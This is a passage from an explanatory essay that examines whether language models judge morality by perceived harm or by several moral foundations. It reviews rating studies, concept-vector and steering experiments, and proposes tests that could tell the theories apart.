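| Selling a neighbour a car and hiding the rust | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| **Correlation with people** | | **1.00** | **0.92** |
| **Average gap** | | **1.0** | **0.3** |

Model A's scores correlate perfectly with people's ratings, but model B's scores are much closer to those ratings. Suppose a developer wants the assistant to object to any act that scores 2 or more. Using people's ratings, it would object to the last two acts. Using model A's scores, it would object to every act except taking the milk.

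According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found this kind of gap when they compared two OpenAI models, including the one Dillion's team had used, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse.

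The models also used few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one model gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This comparison is a bit unfair, because averages over hundreds of people are rarely identical, while a model that answers in round numbers has few possible scores. Still, the repeated scores make it hard to tell which of two bad acts a model rates as worse, since it may have given both the same number.

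The same exaggeration appears when language models are given the Moral Machine experiment, in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports that GPT-4 mostly had the same preferences as people, but stronger ones. On a measure of how much a feature affects the choice, the preference for sparing humans over animals was above 0.9 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for people.

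### What happens when the victim changes

Rewording a scenario is a better test of whether a model responds to harm. The 2025 rewording study wasn't designed to test TDM, but several of its changes removed the victim or the damage and kept most of the words. The table gives average ratings from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
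| Shaking a crying baby → a crying baby doll | −3.49 → −1.62 | −4.00 → −3.46 |
| Closing a lift on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Lashing a pony with a whip → with a blade of grass | −1.96 → −1.10 | −3.58 → −3.56 |

People's ratings moved as TDM would predict. They moved by 2.20 points on average over all 30 scenarios, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini's. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's fell from 0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.53 on the reworded versions. For Llama 3.1, it fell to 0.64. Training a model on people's answers didn't help here, since the correlation fell to 0.61 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments.

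Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. If a sentence merely confuses people, a model's failure to match their ratings isn't very informative. They have a point about the kitten and the mosquito, but a campaign to release "rightfully convicted prisoners" is easy to understand. People rated that campaign −1.35 and one for the wrongfully convicted 2.60, while GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.81 and 3.86.

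For their own test, the researchers rewrote 72 of the old scenarios to vary the help or harm caused, the victim's vulnerability and the agent's intention. None of these studies comes closer to testing models on the parts of TDM's template. A representative sample of 727 Americans rated the old and new versions. Across all 144 scenarios, the correlation between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. On the rewritten scenarios alone, it ranged from 0.89 to 0.95.

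GPT-4o-mini took part in both studies, so the difference in results must come largely from the scenarios and the prompts. The 2026 scenarios are clearer, but they may also be easier. The earlier team kept almost every word the same, so a model that relied on wording would fail. In a more freely rewritten scenario, the wording alone may reveal that the meaning has changed.

This time the researchers also reported error. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but its average squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model. GPT-5 is therefore a little more like model A in the invented table, and Qwen a little more like model B. The researchers also split their human sample in half and found that the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points on a typical scenario. This qualifies counts like Grizzard's 52 out of 60, because a gap can be statistically clear without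 being much bigger than the gap between two groups of Americans.

Dillion and colleagues did not ask the people or the models how harmful the acts were. Harm ratings would have let them check whether changing the victim changes perceived harm, and whether perceived wrongness changes with it.

To measure disagreement among people, researchers often ask a model the same question hundreds of times and use the spread of its answers as a stand-in for the spread of human opinion. It generally worked better to ask the model directly what share of people would choose each rating, or how widely their answers would vary. That is a sensible way to forecast a survey, but correctly predicting that many Americans will call an act very wrong doesn't show how the model itself would treat the act.

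Forecasts also have limits as a replacement for human participants, as Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, soon after the first study appeared. If a model gives a surprising verdict on a new scenario, people might agree with it, or the model might have picked up on something irrelevant in the text. The only way to find out is to ask people. They add that moral opinion can change quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s, while a model's training data stops at some date.

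### Having models rate agents, victims and causes

Varshney proposes using language models to rate intentionality, vulnerability and causation, the inputs to his formula for wrongness. This would fit TDM better than a single wrongness rating, because it would show why the model predicts that people will condemn an act.

The questions come from surveys of people. Researchers measure intentionality by asking how capable someone is of self-control, planning and intentional thought, and vulnerability by asking how capable someone is of feeling pain, hunger or fear. They also ask people to rate how much harm the act causes. Varshney would put the same questions to one or more models. Alternatively, he suggests measuring how close an entity is to words such as "victim" and "suffering" in a model's embedding space, where words with related meanings lie near one another.

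Varshney insists that the ratings should reflect the views of a particular community. Averaging the views of young technology enthusiasts in Tokyo with those of a farming community in Peru would produce what he calls a "ghost model" that describes nobody. So the researcher tells the model whose view to take, or trains it further on data from that community. For a new policy, he would collect separate ratings for the people it affects, the people who carry it out and the public who will judge it.

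The questions need some work, because asking how capable someone is of planning measures agency in general, while the formula depends on whether they intended the particular act. A surgeon who drops a scalpel on a nurse's foot is very good at planning but still did it by accident. Distance between words is a worse measure. "Dentist" probably appears near "pain" quite often, but dentists aren't especially vulnerable.

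There is also little evidence that models can identify agents, patients and causes, judge the degree of each, and do so for a given persona. Varshney cites Zhou and colleagues to support the claim that they can. But Zhou and colleagues asked models to describe norms, bad feelings and possible harms in words, and to give a verdict of 0 or 1. They didn't ask for degrees or compare a model's account of the harm with people's ratings of it.

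Evidence that language models can speak for a community is mixed. The 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues also used 38 questions on family and gender roles from a survey of 32 countries. On the 36 questions with fixed answer options, GPT-4.1's estimates of national averages correlated 0.60 with the real ones, and Llama 3.3's correlated 0.50. Llama's answers correlated only 0.28 with a real participant's when it got that person's age, sex, religion, education and other details. National averages are easier to predict than individuals, and Varshney needs only averages. But GPT-4.1 predicted the United States far better than Japan, and a community that people have written little about could well be even harder to predict. Varshney also warns of a bias towards Western views.

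To validate the proposal, a researcher could choose a community and write a hundred or so scenarios, including some harmless wrongs. One group of people from the community would rate intention, vulnerability and causation. Another group would rate wrongness, so that nobody's verdict on an act could influence their ratings of the victim. The researcher would ask the model about each element in a separate conversation, for the same reason. She could then check several things:

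- whether the model's ratings of each element match the community's in level as well as order
- whether both change by similar amounts when the victim becomes a doll or the injury becomes an accident
- whether the model's three ratings, once combined, predict the community's wrongness ratings for scenarios that she didn't use to fit the formula
- whether they predict better than simply asking the model how wrong the community would find the act

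The last check is the most demanding because models already predict average verdicts quite well in one step, at least for Americans. If the three ratings can't improve on that, they might still help explain a verdict, but only if they pass the first two checks.

### What a harm scale would miss

If MFT is right, a scale that measures only harm will give low scores to some acts that people condemn. For example, the coach who roots for the other team hurts nobody in any obvious way, so a model might rate the harm near zero, and a developer who relied on that rating wouldn't expect the fans to be furious. Kirgis found that 21 newer models rated disloyalty as less wrong than people did, which is more reason to worry about this weakness than two mistakes by GPT-3.5.

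A single wrongness score can capture wrongs that don't involve harm, since people can call an act wrong for any reason. But it can hide errors that cancel out. A model that rates cruelty half a point too high and disloyalty half a point too low can still have the right average and a high correlation with people's ratings. Only separate scores for each kind of act would reveal the two errors.

A harm-based prompt can also miss unfairness. Zhou and colleagues give the example of someone who expects a roommate to pay her share of the internet bill although she wasn't there to use it. With the justice prompt, GPT-4 wrote that this might be unfair because she hadn't benefited from the service. With the TDM prompt, it wrote that she might feel frustrated. People often feel frustrated about paying bills they owe, so her frustration doesn't explain what is unfair about this one. On the justice section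 of ETHICS, the TDM prompt lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 77% to 70.5%, while the justice prompt raised it to 81.5%. The test had only 200 cases, and it favoured the justice prompt because Hendrycks and colleagues had built that section around justice. Still, the results suggest that asking who might get hurt doesn't adequately replace asking what someone deserves.

A harm theorist can fairly answer that these scales define harm too narrowly. The TDM prompt covered physical and mental harm to individuals and society, which left no obvious place for damage to a soul, to God or to a mother who has died, all of which can count as harm under TDM. A better scale would let respondents name any victim and say how badly it suffers.

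That would make the scale fairer to TDM, but it might still miss some moral judgments. Some people might call burning the mother's letters very wrong and, even when given every chance to name a victim, answer that nobody was harmed. A harm scale would score their view of the act as zero, however wide its definition of a victim.

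## Whether models represent morality along one dimension or several

A language model might rate cruelty and sacrilege as equally wrong because it processes them in the same way, or it might process them differently and arrive at the same rating. Researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone, so some have examined the activity inside models as they process moral texts. They have found that texts about different moral foundations produce somewhat different activity. One group takes this as evidence for pluralism, but a model that judged everything by harm could show the same differences.

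### How to make a concept vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers often use the list for the last word or piece of a word in a text, because the model predicts the next word from it.

To make a concept vector for purity, researchers run two classes of text through the model, such as sentences about impure acts and sentences about breaches of social norms. They average the activations for each class and subtract one average from the other:

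v = (average for purity texts) − (average for social norm texts)

Suppose a model represented each text with only two numbers. If the purity texts average (5, 4) and the social norm texts average (1, 1), the difference is (4, 3). Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6), a vector of length 1.

Researchers then project new texts onto this vector by multiplying each of a text's numbers by the matching number in the vector and adding the results. A text at (3, 2) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, and a text at (1, 2) scores 2.0. The higher score means that the text at (3, 2) is more like the purity sentences along this direction.

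The method produces a vector for any two classes whose averages differ, whatever the reason. If the purity sentences were longer, the vector would partly measure length.

### The single moral direction

An early result of this kind came from BERT, a 2018 Google model. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues reported that BERT had a "moral direction" that reflected people's views of what is right and wrong to do. They hoped this direction could help reduce bias and toxic output in language models.

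BERT is long out of date, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. It showed that a model can learn common opinions about right and wrong from ordinary text, but not that those opinions rest on harm. A single direction can rank acts from worst to best even when they are bad for different reasons, just as critics can rate comedies and thrillers on the same scale while liking them for different qualities.

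The number of directions also depends on how many comparisons the researchers make, because each comparison gives one direction and these directions usually differ. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a paper on how models refuse requests, used three datasets: stories about moral choices, fables, and statements about everyday conduct. Each dataset gave one moral direction, and the three directions together spanned three dimensions. The stories alone gave one dominant direction, which accounted for only 7.5% of the variation in the differences between paired texts.

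### Five foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* applied the method to the five original foundations. The researchers used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested a base version of each, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions, for 14 in total.

They made their vectors from the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV). The original set is small, so they had GPT-5 mini write more sentences, bringing the total to just over 200 for each foundation and for social norms. Experts reviewed the new sentences, and 39 people, mainly PhD students, rated a mix of old and new ones for wrongness. The average ratings were close, at 3.45 out of 5 for the originals and 3.31 for the new ones.

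The researchers then projected hand-labelled Reddit posts on the vectors. They kept only posts with a single, confident label, which left out the posts where foundations overlap. For each foundation, they checked whether posts with that label scored higher than comparison texts, which they describe in some places as non-moral posts and in others as social norm samples. They measured the separation as

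W̃ = W₁ / σ

where W₁ is the average distance by which one would have to shift the scores of one group to match those of the other, and σ is the typical spread within the groups. A value of 0.5 means that the groups are about half a standard deviation apart.

All 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation showed some separation, from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was usually the clearest, with a median of 0.39, and loyalty the least clear, with a median of 0.24.

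These differences are small. The researchers also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen labelled post scores higher on the relevant vector than a randomly chosen comparison text. Random guessing would give 0.5. Every base case was above 0.55, but the medians across base models ranged only from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the separation, because the researchers reported the layer where it was largest for each case. They considered only layers where the labelled posts scored higher, as expected, so a case could fail only if those posts scored lower in every layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they scored lower in about a third of the layers. A stricter test would use half of the posts to choose the layer and the other half to measure the separation.

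However, the test was hard because Reddit posts are longer and messier than vignettes. A vector made from one kind of text may transfer badly to the other even if the model distinguishes the foundations well, so the weak separation is more reason to doubt the vectors than the models.

Further training had no consistent effect. It increased the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.35 and for purity in Mistral-7B by 0.25, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. Separation changed little in the largest Llama model. The researchers conclude that further training rearranges moral structure that the base model already has. That seems right, since the base models already showed some separation. But they measured each change at the layer where the base model had done best, so some decline was likely regardless of the training's effect.

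### Which foundations the models keep apart

A foundation can differ from social norms without differing from the other foundations. In an appendix, the researchers compared the foundations with each other. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, with separations of 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and purity was distinct from the other foundations in 12. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, for example, purity and authority were 0.82 apart, compared with 0.07 for loyalty and authority.

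This looks more like three groups than five: care, purity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority. It doesn't match MFT's division into individualizing and binding foundations either. It's a little closer to Haidt and Joseph's original list, which didn't separate loyalty from authority.

### What the vectors respond to

A concept vector can mix several things, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders to take the vectors apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of tens of thousands. At each layer they sampled, the researchers picked the ten features closest in direction to each foundation's vector. GPT-5.1 then described the texts that activated each feature most strongly and assigned the feature to a foundation where possible. Human reviewers corrected about 8% of the descriptions.

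Some features fit their foundation well. Care features responded to accounts of atrocities and to definitions of compassion. Others seem to respond to ordinary subject matter. One authority feature responded to polite, expert-style answers to questions, and another to job titles containing the word "assistant". A care feature responded to descriptions of low-calorie food, and a purity feature responded to texts about health and immunity, including one on how the body breaks down a drug. GPT-5.1 did not confidently assign any features to loyalty.

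*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with such labels. The researchers found features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones, then tested them on new phrases with and without the word "morally" at the end. The features responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to phrases about moral conduct. The response mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the word, so most of these supposedly moral features were detecting the word "morally".

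### Steering the answers

Steering tests whether a direction affects what a model does. Researchers add some amount α of the vector v to the activation h while the model answers:

h′ = h + αv

In the two-number example, adding 2 × (0.8, 0.6) to a text at (1, 2) moves it to (2.6, 3.2), which is closer to the purity texts. If the model's answers change too, the direction at least influences them.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, the researchers added each foundation's vector while the models answered the MFQ-2, in amounts up to 20% of the usual size of the activation. In 68 of 70 cases, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount added and fell when they subtracted the vector. The models they checked lost at most 2.25 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, so steering hadn't simply broken them. Steering with the ten sparse features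 usually had a larger effect.

This is better evidence than the Reddit posts provide, but 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tried every layer and picked the one with the steepest rise among those where the score rose in a nearly straight line. A success therefore means that the vector worked in at least one of several dozen layers. They don't report how often a random vector would pass the same test.

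They also scored only the foundation they were steering, so a loyalty vector that raised every score on the questionnaire would still count as a success. This is a realistic worry, because when Andersen and Dichas steered Gemma 4 towards loyalty, its authority score rose more than its loyalty score did.

The researchers tested whether steering with a vector that pointed from authority towards care affected the models' answers to other questionnaires. On a questionnaire about general values, 76% of the changes went in the direction that psychologists would predict. Steering should also have made the models describe themselves as more liberal, but it did so in only 4 of the 14. The researchers suggest this may be because one political question is a noisy measure and because developers train models not to take political sides.

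### Why separate directions don't refute the harm account

The researchers write that their results provide "computational support for pluralist theories of morality over single-dimension harm-based accounts". They reason that if morality were only about harm, the moral foundations would all lie along a single direction, but they found that the foundations did not.

But the vignettes were already sorted by foundation, so each vector captures whatever distinguishes one foundation's vignettes from another's. As with the brain scans, that may just be their subject matter. Any competent language model would distinguish a scene in a morgue from one in a classroom, however it represented morality.

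TDM also predicts that the piles will differ, because people see harm in acts of many kinds. We can show this by extending the two-number example. Suppose that one number tracks the subject of a text and the other tracks perceived harm, with these averages:

| Texts | Subject | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 1 | 1 |
| Purity | 5 | 4 |
| Care | −3 | 4 |

The purity vector is still (0.8, 0.6). The care vector is (−4, 3) divided by 5, or (−0.8, 0.6). Researchers compare such vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here the cosine is −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28, so the vectors point in clearly different directions.

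Suppose that this model's wrongness ratings depend only on the harm number. The ratings are then exactly proportional to perceived harm, as people's are according to TDM, yet the model has separate vectors for purity and care. Steering with the purity vector also raises the wrongness ratings, because it raises the harm number. All the researchers' findings could be true of this model.

They would have needed to measure perceived harm to rule it out, but they made no vector for perceived harm and asked their 39 raters how wrong the acts were, not how harmful. The care vector isn't a substitute, because care in MFT is much narrower than perceived harm.

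Elsewhere the researchers are more cautious, saying it is "unclear" how the structure they found relates to TDM and that their comparisons between foundations "should not be read as a direct test of MFT". This reading of their results is right, and it contradicts their conclusion about pluralism.

### What the foundations have in common

If a model judged acts by harm, its foundation vectors should also have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found that they do. Using three base models from the OLMo family, he trained a simple classifier for each of six foundations, including liberty, to tell moral sentences from neutral sentences on similar topics. He used each classifier's weights as the foundation's vector. The classifiers were almost always right on the few sentences held back for testing.

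In the smallest model, the average cosine between the directions for the six foundations was about 0.26 at a middle layer. The same method gave 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality. So the foundations had distinct directions that overlapped modestly. Loyalty and authority were the closest pair at that layer, with a cosine of 0.33, which agrees with the other study's results for its 14 models.

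The six directions also spanned five dimensions, but this does little to support pluralism. Reblitz-Richardson points out that five is the most this method can give for six directions, and that random directions score the same. When he had a program group moral texts by their activations, without giving it the foundations, the groups hardly matched the foundations (0.03, where 1 is a perfect match). The foundations are easy to find if one looks for them, but they aren't the main way moral texts differ inside the model.

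The common part could equally be perceived harm, wrongness in general or strong emotion, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he didn't control for emotion. His replication with the MFV is less convincing. It gave an average cosine of up to 0.62, but it compared every foundation with the same neutral texts. When he did that with non-moral concepts, their average cosine rose to 0.53, so most of the overlap could come from the shared comparison. The direction for a given foundation also changed a lot between datasets, with a cosine between the two versions of only 0.07 for authority and 0.21 for liberty. These values are higher than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but they suggest that each version mostly reflected the sentences in its own dataset.

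Liga and colleagues tested which parts of a model affect its verdicts. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, or by another standard, such as etiquette or prudence. Five people checked the pairs before they were shown to 14 models. The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

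In each model, the ten heads already found to strongly affect moral verdicts mattered about as much for the other standards. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs when the prompt contained "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. Disabling them also removed more than a third of the difference the models showed between acceptable and unacceptable acts in scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. A single direction, made only from non-moral standards, shifted the models' verdicts on every kind of pair.

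Yet the same models could tell the standards apart. When asked which standard a phrase involved, they gave the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time. The researchers also removed or replaced the direction associated with moral words in eight of the models. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better moral option, but only by 2% to 11%. A category can therefore be easy to read from a model's activations and still have little effect on its verdict, which is a serious problem for any argument that infers separate kinds of judgment from separate directions.

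This process of evaluation isn't specific to harm, though a harm theorist might welcome the finding that many subjects feed into it. When the prompt didn't contain "morally", the heads were as important for phrases about winning or losing a raffle as for phrases about bad manners. According to TDM, harm separates a moral wrong from bad manners, but these heads played the same role for both. The moral pairs covered harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty but not purity, the subject that most divides the two theories.

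### An experiment that could tell the theories apart

A researcher could make a vector for perceived harm and see what changes when it is removed from the model. She would start with pairs of texts on the same subject that people rate as differing in harm. The pairs would cover every moral foundation and include cases of spiritual damage. She would also include injuries that are nobody's fault, so that the vector doesn't just measure wrongness.

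She would then remove this direction from the model's activations and ask the model to rate how wrong various acts are. Suppose its ratings of cruelty fall sharply. If its rating of the man who has sex with a frozen chicken falls just as much, its judgments depend on perceived harm, as TDM describes. If it still rates the man's act "very wrong", it can also condemn acts without relying on perceived harm, as MFT would lead us to expect.

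The researcher would need to check the second result by also asking the model how harmful each act is, because a model may store information about harm in more than one direction. She can only conclude that something other than harm is keeping the chicken rating high if the model's harm ratings have fallen to nearly zero.

She could also remove the harm part from the purity vector and steer with the rest. In the invented model, only the subject number would remain, and adding to it would change nothing. If steering made a real model condemn impure acts more severely without changing its harm ratings, that would be evidence for a separate concern with purity. She would need to score all the foundations, compare the effect with that of random vectors, and use separate texts to choose the layer.

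### Whether a model can tell us about people

Even a clear result would be about a language model, but it could also be evidence about people, because models learn from what people write and people pass on much of their morality through language. If human moral thought has a structure, some of it should show up in text, and a model may pick it up.

A model can learn any distinction that people write about consistently, whether or not it reflects a real difference in psychology. For example, it can presumably separate descriptions of Leos from descriptions of Virgos, but that doesn't show that human personality comes in twelve kinds. A model's training data also probably includes discussions of the moral foundations, and the data may understate how much harm people perceive, because writers don't always mention the victims they see.

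The finding is also awkward for MFT's claim that the foundations are partly innate, because a language model has no evolved moral instincts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* stresses that pluralistic structure can emerge from "language alone". If it can, finding separate foundations in people's answers is weaker evidence that evolution produced them. A defender of MFT can reply that evolved minds wrote the text, but we can't use a model trained on that text to determine which of its moral distinctions come from evolution and which from culture.

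The researchers attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance, and don't count it against MFT. That explanation is reasonable, though they didn't test it. But the distance between care and purity may also come from training, or from the vignettes, so to be consistent, it shouldn't count in MFT's favour.

Models may be more useful for suggesting experiments on people. If a model still condemned certain impure acts after a researcher removed its representation of perceived harm, psychologists could ask people whether they see a victim in those acts.

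## How the dispute changes the reading of a model's score

One loyalty item in the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) describes an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Americans in the original study, *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015), gave the joke an average rating of 2.0 out of 4, or "somewhat wrong", as reproduced by Wasson and colleagues. Suppose a language model rates it 1, "not too wrong". This would be unsurprising, since models differ from people most on loyalty. But the low rating could have several causes, and the right correction, if any, depends on the cause.

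### Three explanations of one rating

Someone who accepts MFT would probably say that the model gives loyalty little weight. If so, it probably also underrates how wrong other disloyal acts are, including ones that do serious damage. The obvious correction is to train it on examples of disloyalty that people condemn.

Someone who accepts TDM would look for a victim the model missed. A company can't feel pain, and its results may already be public, so the model may rate the joke as nearly harmless. People who rate it 2 may be picturing the man's colleagues, who look foolish and could lose their jobs if clients hear about it. On this view, the developer should teach the model whom people see as vulnerable when someone lets down a company, a team or a country, and doesn't need to add loyalty as a separate concern.

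Kirgis conjectures that training models to be honest lowers their loyalty ratings, a third explanation that is compatible with both theories. The company did have a bad year, so the employee is only being candid. If that is why the model excuses him, the developer would have to change how the model weighs honesty against loyalty, and could leave its treatment of harm unchanged.

The six loyalty items that Wasson and colleagues used allow a simple test of this conjecture. Four are about something a person says: the employee's joke, an ambassador's joke about Americans, a former general's statement that he would never buy an American product, and a mayor's remark that the neighbouring town is much better than his own. In the other two, a coach celebrates with the team that has just beaten his, and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rivals. The bake sale doesn't involve anyone's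 honesty, so if models underrate it as much as the mayor's remark, honesty probably isn't the main reason for their low loyalty ratings.

Cases that set the two values directly against each other would be a better test. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) includes several. In one, a person discovers that a close friend at the same organisation has made a significant error that nobody else has noticed. If the conjecture is right, models will favour speaking up in such cases more than people do.

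The model may also classify the joke as bad manners rather than as a matter of loyalty. Wasson and colleagues admit that they didn't check whether models assign the vignettes to the same foundations as people do, or agree with people about how severe they are. A researcher can at least ask the model which kind of wrong, if any, the joke is.

### The cost of the wrong correction

Suppose the problem was that the model failed to take the man's colleagues into account, but the developer trains it to condemn disloyalty. Its rating of the joke rises to 2, and the test result looks fine. The model may now also condemn an employee who tells a regulator that his company is dumping waste, because he is disloyal too. It may still fail to take the staff into account when a manager gambles with their pension fund.

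The opposite mistake is to teach a model with a loyalty problem that companies are easily hurt. It might then treat a customer's honest bad review as an injury. If the developer instead acts on the honesty conjecture and weakens the model's training in honesty, the model may lie more readily, which would be worse than a low score on an office joke.

Even if a model's score is corrected in the right way, it may still not match the advice the model gives. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to 17 models and asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager. The models' scores on the foundations didn't match the values their advice supported.

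This result has limits. GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice supported a value, and a model can advise against loyalty in a dilemma because something else matters more. The MFQ is also about general principles, so the vignettes might predict advice better. Still, a developer who has raised a model's rating of the joke should also check what the model tells an employee who is tempted to make a similar one.

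### A study that could separate the explanations

A researcher could start by having the model rate the act in every vignette, including the breaches of social norms. She would ask, in separate conversations, how wrong the act is, how much harm it does, how vulnerable those affected are, how clearly it breaks a social norm, and how odd it is. Separate groups of people would answer the same questions.

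No published study seems to do all this with language models, but psychologists have done parts of it with people. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, 25 hospital employees in Tehran rated 150 short scenarios on 13 scales, including harm, breaches of social norms, frequency and moral appropriateness. In *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018) had Americans and Australians rate film clips of immoral acts for wrongness, weirdness and relevance to the moral foundations.

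The researcher would then run a regression, which estimates how much each rating adds to wrongness when the others stay the same:

W = b₀ + b₁H + b₂V + b₃N + b₄O + c

W is the wrongness rating, and H, V, N and O are the ratings of harm, vulnerability, norm violation and oddness. b₀ is a starting value, and every other b is a weight. The term c depends on the vignette's foundation label and is zero for breaches of social norms. For loyalty, c is how much more wrong a disloyal act is rated than a breach of social norms with the same four ratings.

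If TDM is right about people, harm will have a large weight and c will be close to zero for every foundation. Norm violation may have some weight too, because it is one of TDM's three elements. If MFT is right, c will be clearly above zero for loyalty.

To explain the model's low rating, the researcher would fit the equation once to people's answers and once to the model's. Suppose for simplicity that W = H + c, and that people rate the joke's wrongness 2 while the model rates it 1. If people also rate its harm 2 and the model rates it 1, perceived harm accounts for the whole gap. If both rate its harm 1, perceived harm accounts for none of the gap, and people's extra point must come from c.

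### Why the regression isn't enough

The regression would give the same result if people rated acts as harmful because they had judged them wrong, a process called dyadic completion. Likewise, a model may rate an act as harmless because people excuse such acts in its training text.

The loyalty term is also hard to interpret, because c can reflect harm that imprecise ratings miss, or anything else the loyalty vignettes share, such as their public settings.

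The loyalty violations in the vignettes are relatively mild, and the designers kept only acts that people condemned mainly for the intended reason. So the set contains few if any cases of disloyalty that does terrible harm, and the regression would have to extrapolate to such cases.

### Changing the harm and keeping the disloyalty

To get around these problems, the researcher has to change the story. She could write four versions in which a man jokes with the company's competitors about its bad year:

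| | The competitors have all read the figures | He knows the joke could cost the company's staff their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **He works for the company** | Disloyal, almost harmless | Disloyal and harmful |
| **He works for an unrelated firm** | Neither | Harmful only |

TDM predicts that people will condemn the joke in proportion to the harm they see. They should hardly mind the employee's joke if it reveals nothing new to the competitors, and they should judge him no more harshly than an outsider whose joke seems equally harmful. MFT predicts that people will judge the employee more harshly than the outsider even when they see equal harm in both jokes, and will still find his harmless joke somewhat wrong.

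The model's answers would show what to correct. If it gives loyalty too little weight, its ratings will rise with the harm about as much as people's do, but it will rate the employee and the outsider almost the same. If it overlooked the victims, its rating will rise to match people's once the story mentions them. A fifth version, in which the employee invents the bad year, would test the honesty conjecture. If the conjecture is right, the gap between the model's rating and people's should shrink, because the employee is now dishonest as well as disloyal.

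Keeping the disloyalty constant is hard. An employee who knowingly endangers his colleagues' jobs has probably betrayed them more seriously, so a pluralist could attribute the higher rating to loyalty. A harm theorist could argue that a joke hurts more when it comes from a colleague. The researcher should therefore ask other people how disloyal and how harmful each version seems, and keep only the comparisons in which just one of the two changes. If she can't find any after many attempts, that would modestly support TDM, which treats disloyalty as harm to a group.

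She also has to control the wording. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, for example, asked for each new care item to be one plain sentence of fewer than 25 words about emotional harm, and ruled out physical harm, threats, authority roles and conflicts between groups. Loyalty items need similar rules, and the employer should stay the same across versions, because a model might rate disloyalty to a charity as worse than disloyalty to a tobacco company. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* changed the groups mentioned in loyalty items and raised a similar concern, that the new items measured how much people liked the groups.

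People respond to changes in severity. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) generated matched scenarios with mild or severe harm, and people's ratings of the two differed by 1.42 points. A model may respond less. If it gives all the versions of the joke the same rating, as GPT-4o-mini nearly did with some reworded scenarios in an earlier study, it is probably reacting to the wording, and none of the three explanations fits.

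One story about one employee would show little about loyalty in general, so the researcher needs dozens of different acts. Her results for people would be relevant to the dispute between the theories, but her results for the model would mainly help its developer decide what to correct, because a model can neglect loyalty whether or not people have a separate mechanism for it.

### Whether two theories are enough

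Oliver Curry's theory of morality as cooperation is another candidate besides TDM and MFT. It holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of working and living together, and loyalty to one's group is one of its seven domains. On this view, the model may have failed to treat the company as a group whose members rely on one another. The theory has its own questionnaire, and Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the stability of people's answers to that questionnaire and to the MFQ.

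Shalom Schwartz's theory covers more than morality. It sorts what people find important in life into ten basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence. It would be a poor way to investigate the employee's joke, because it puts loyalty and honesty together under benevolence, which would hide the conflict Kirgis suspects. MFT's creators also wanted something different from a list of values. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) argued that morality is not just a subset of what value inventories assess.

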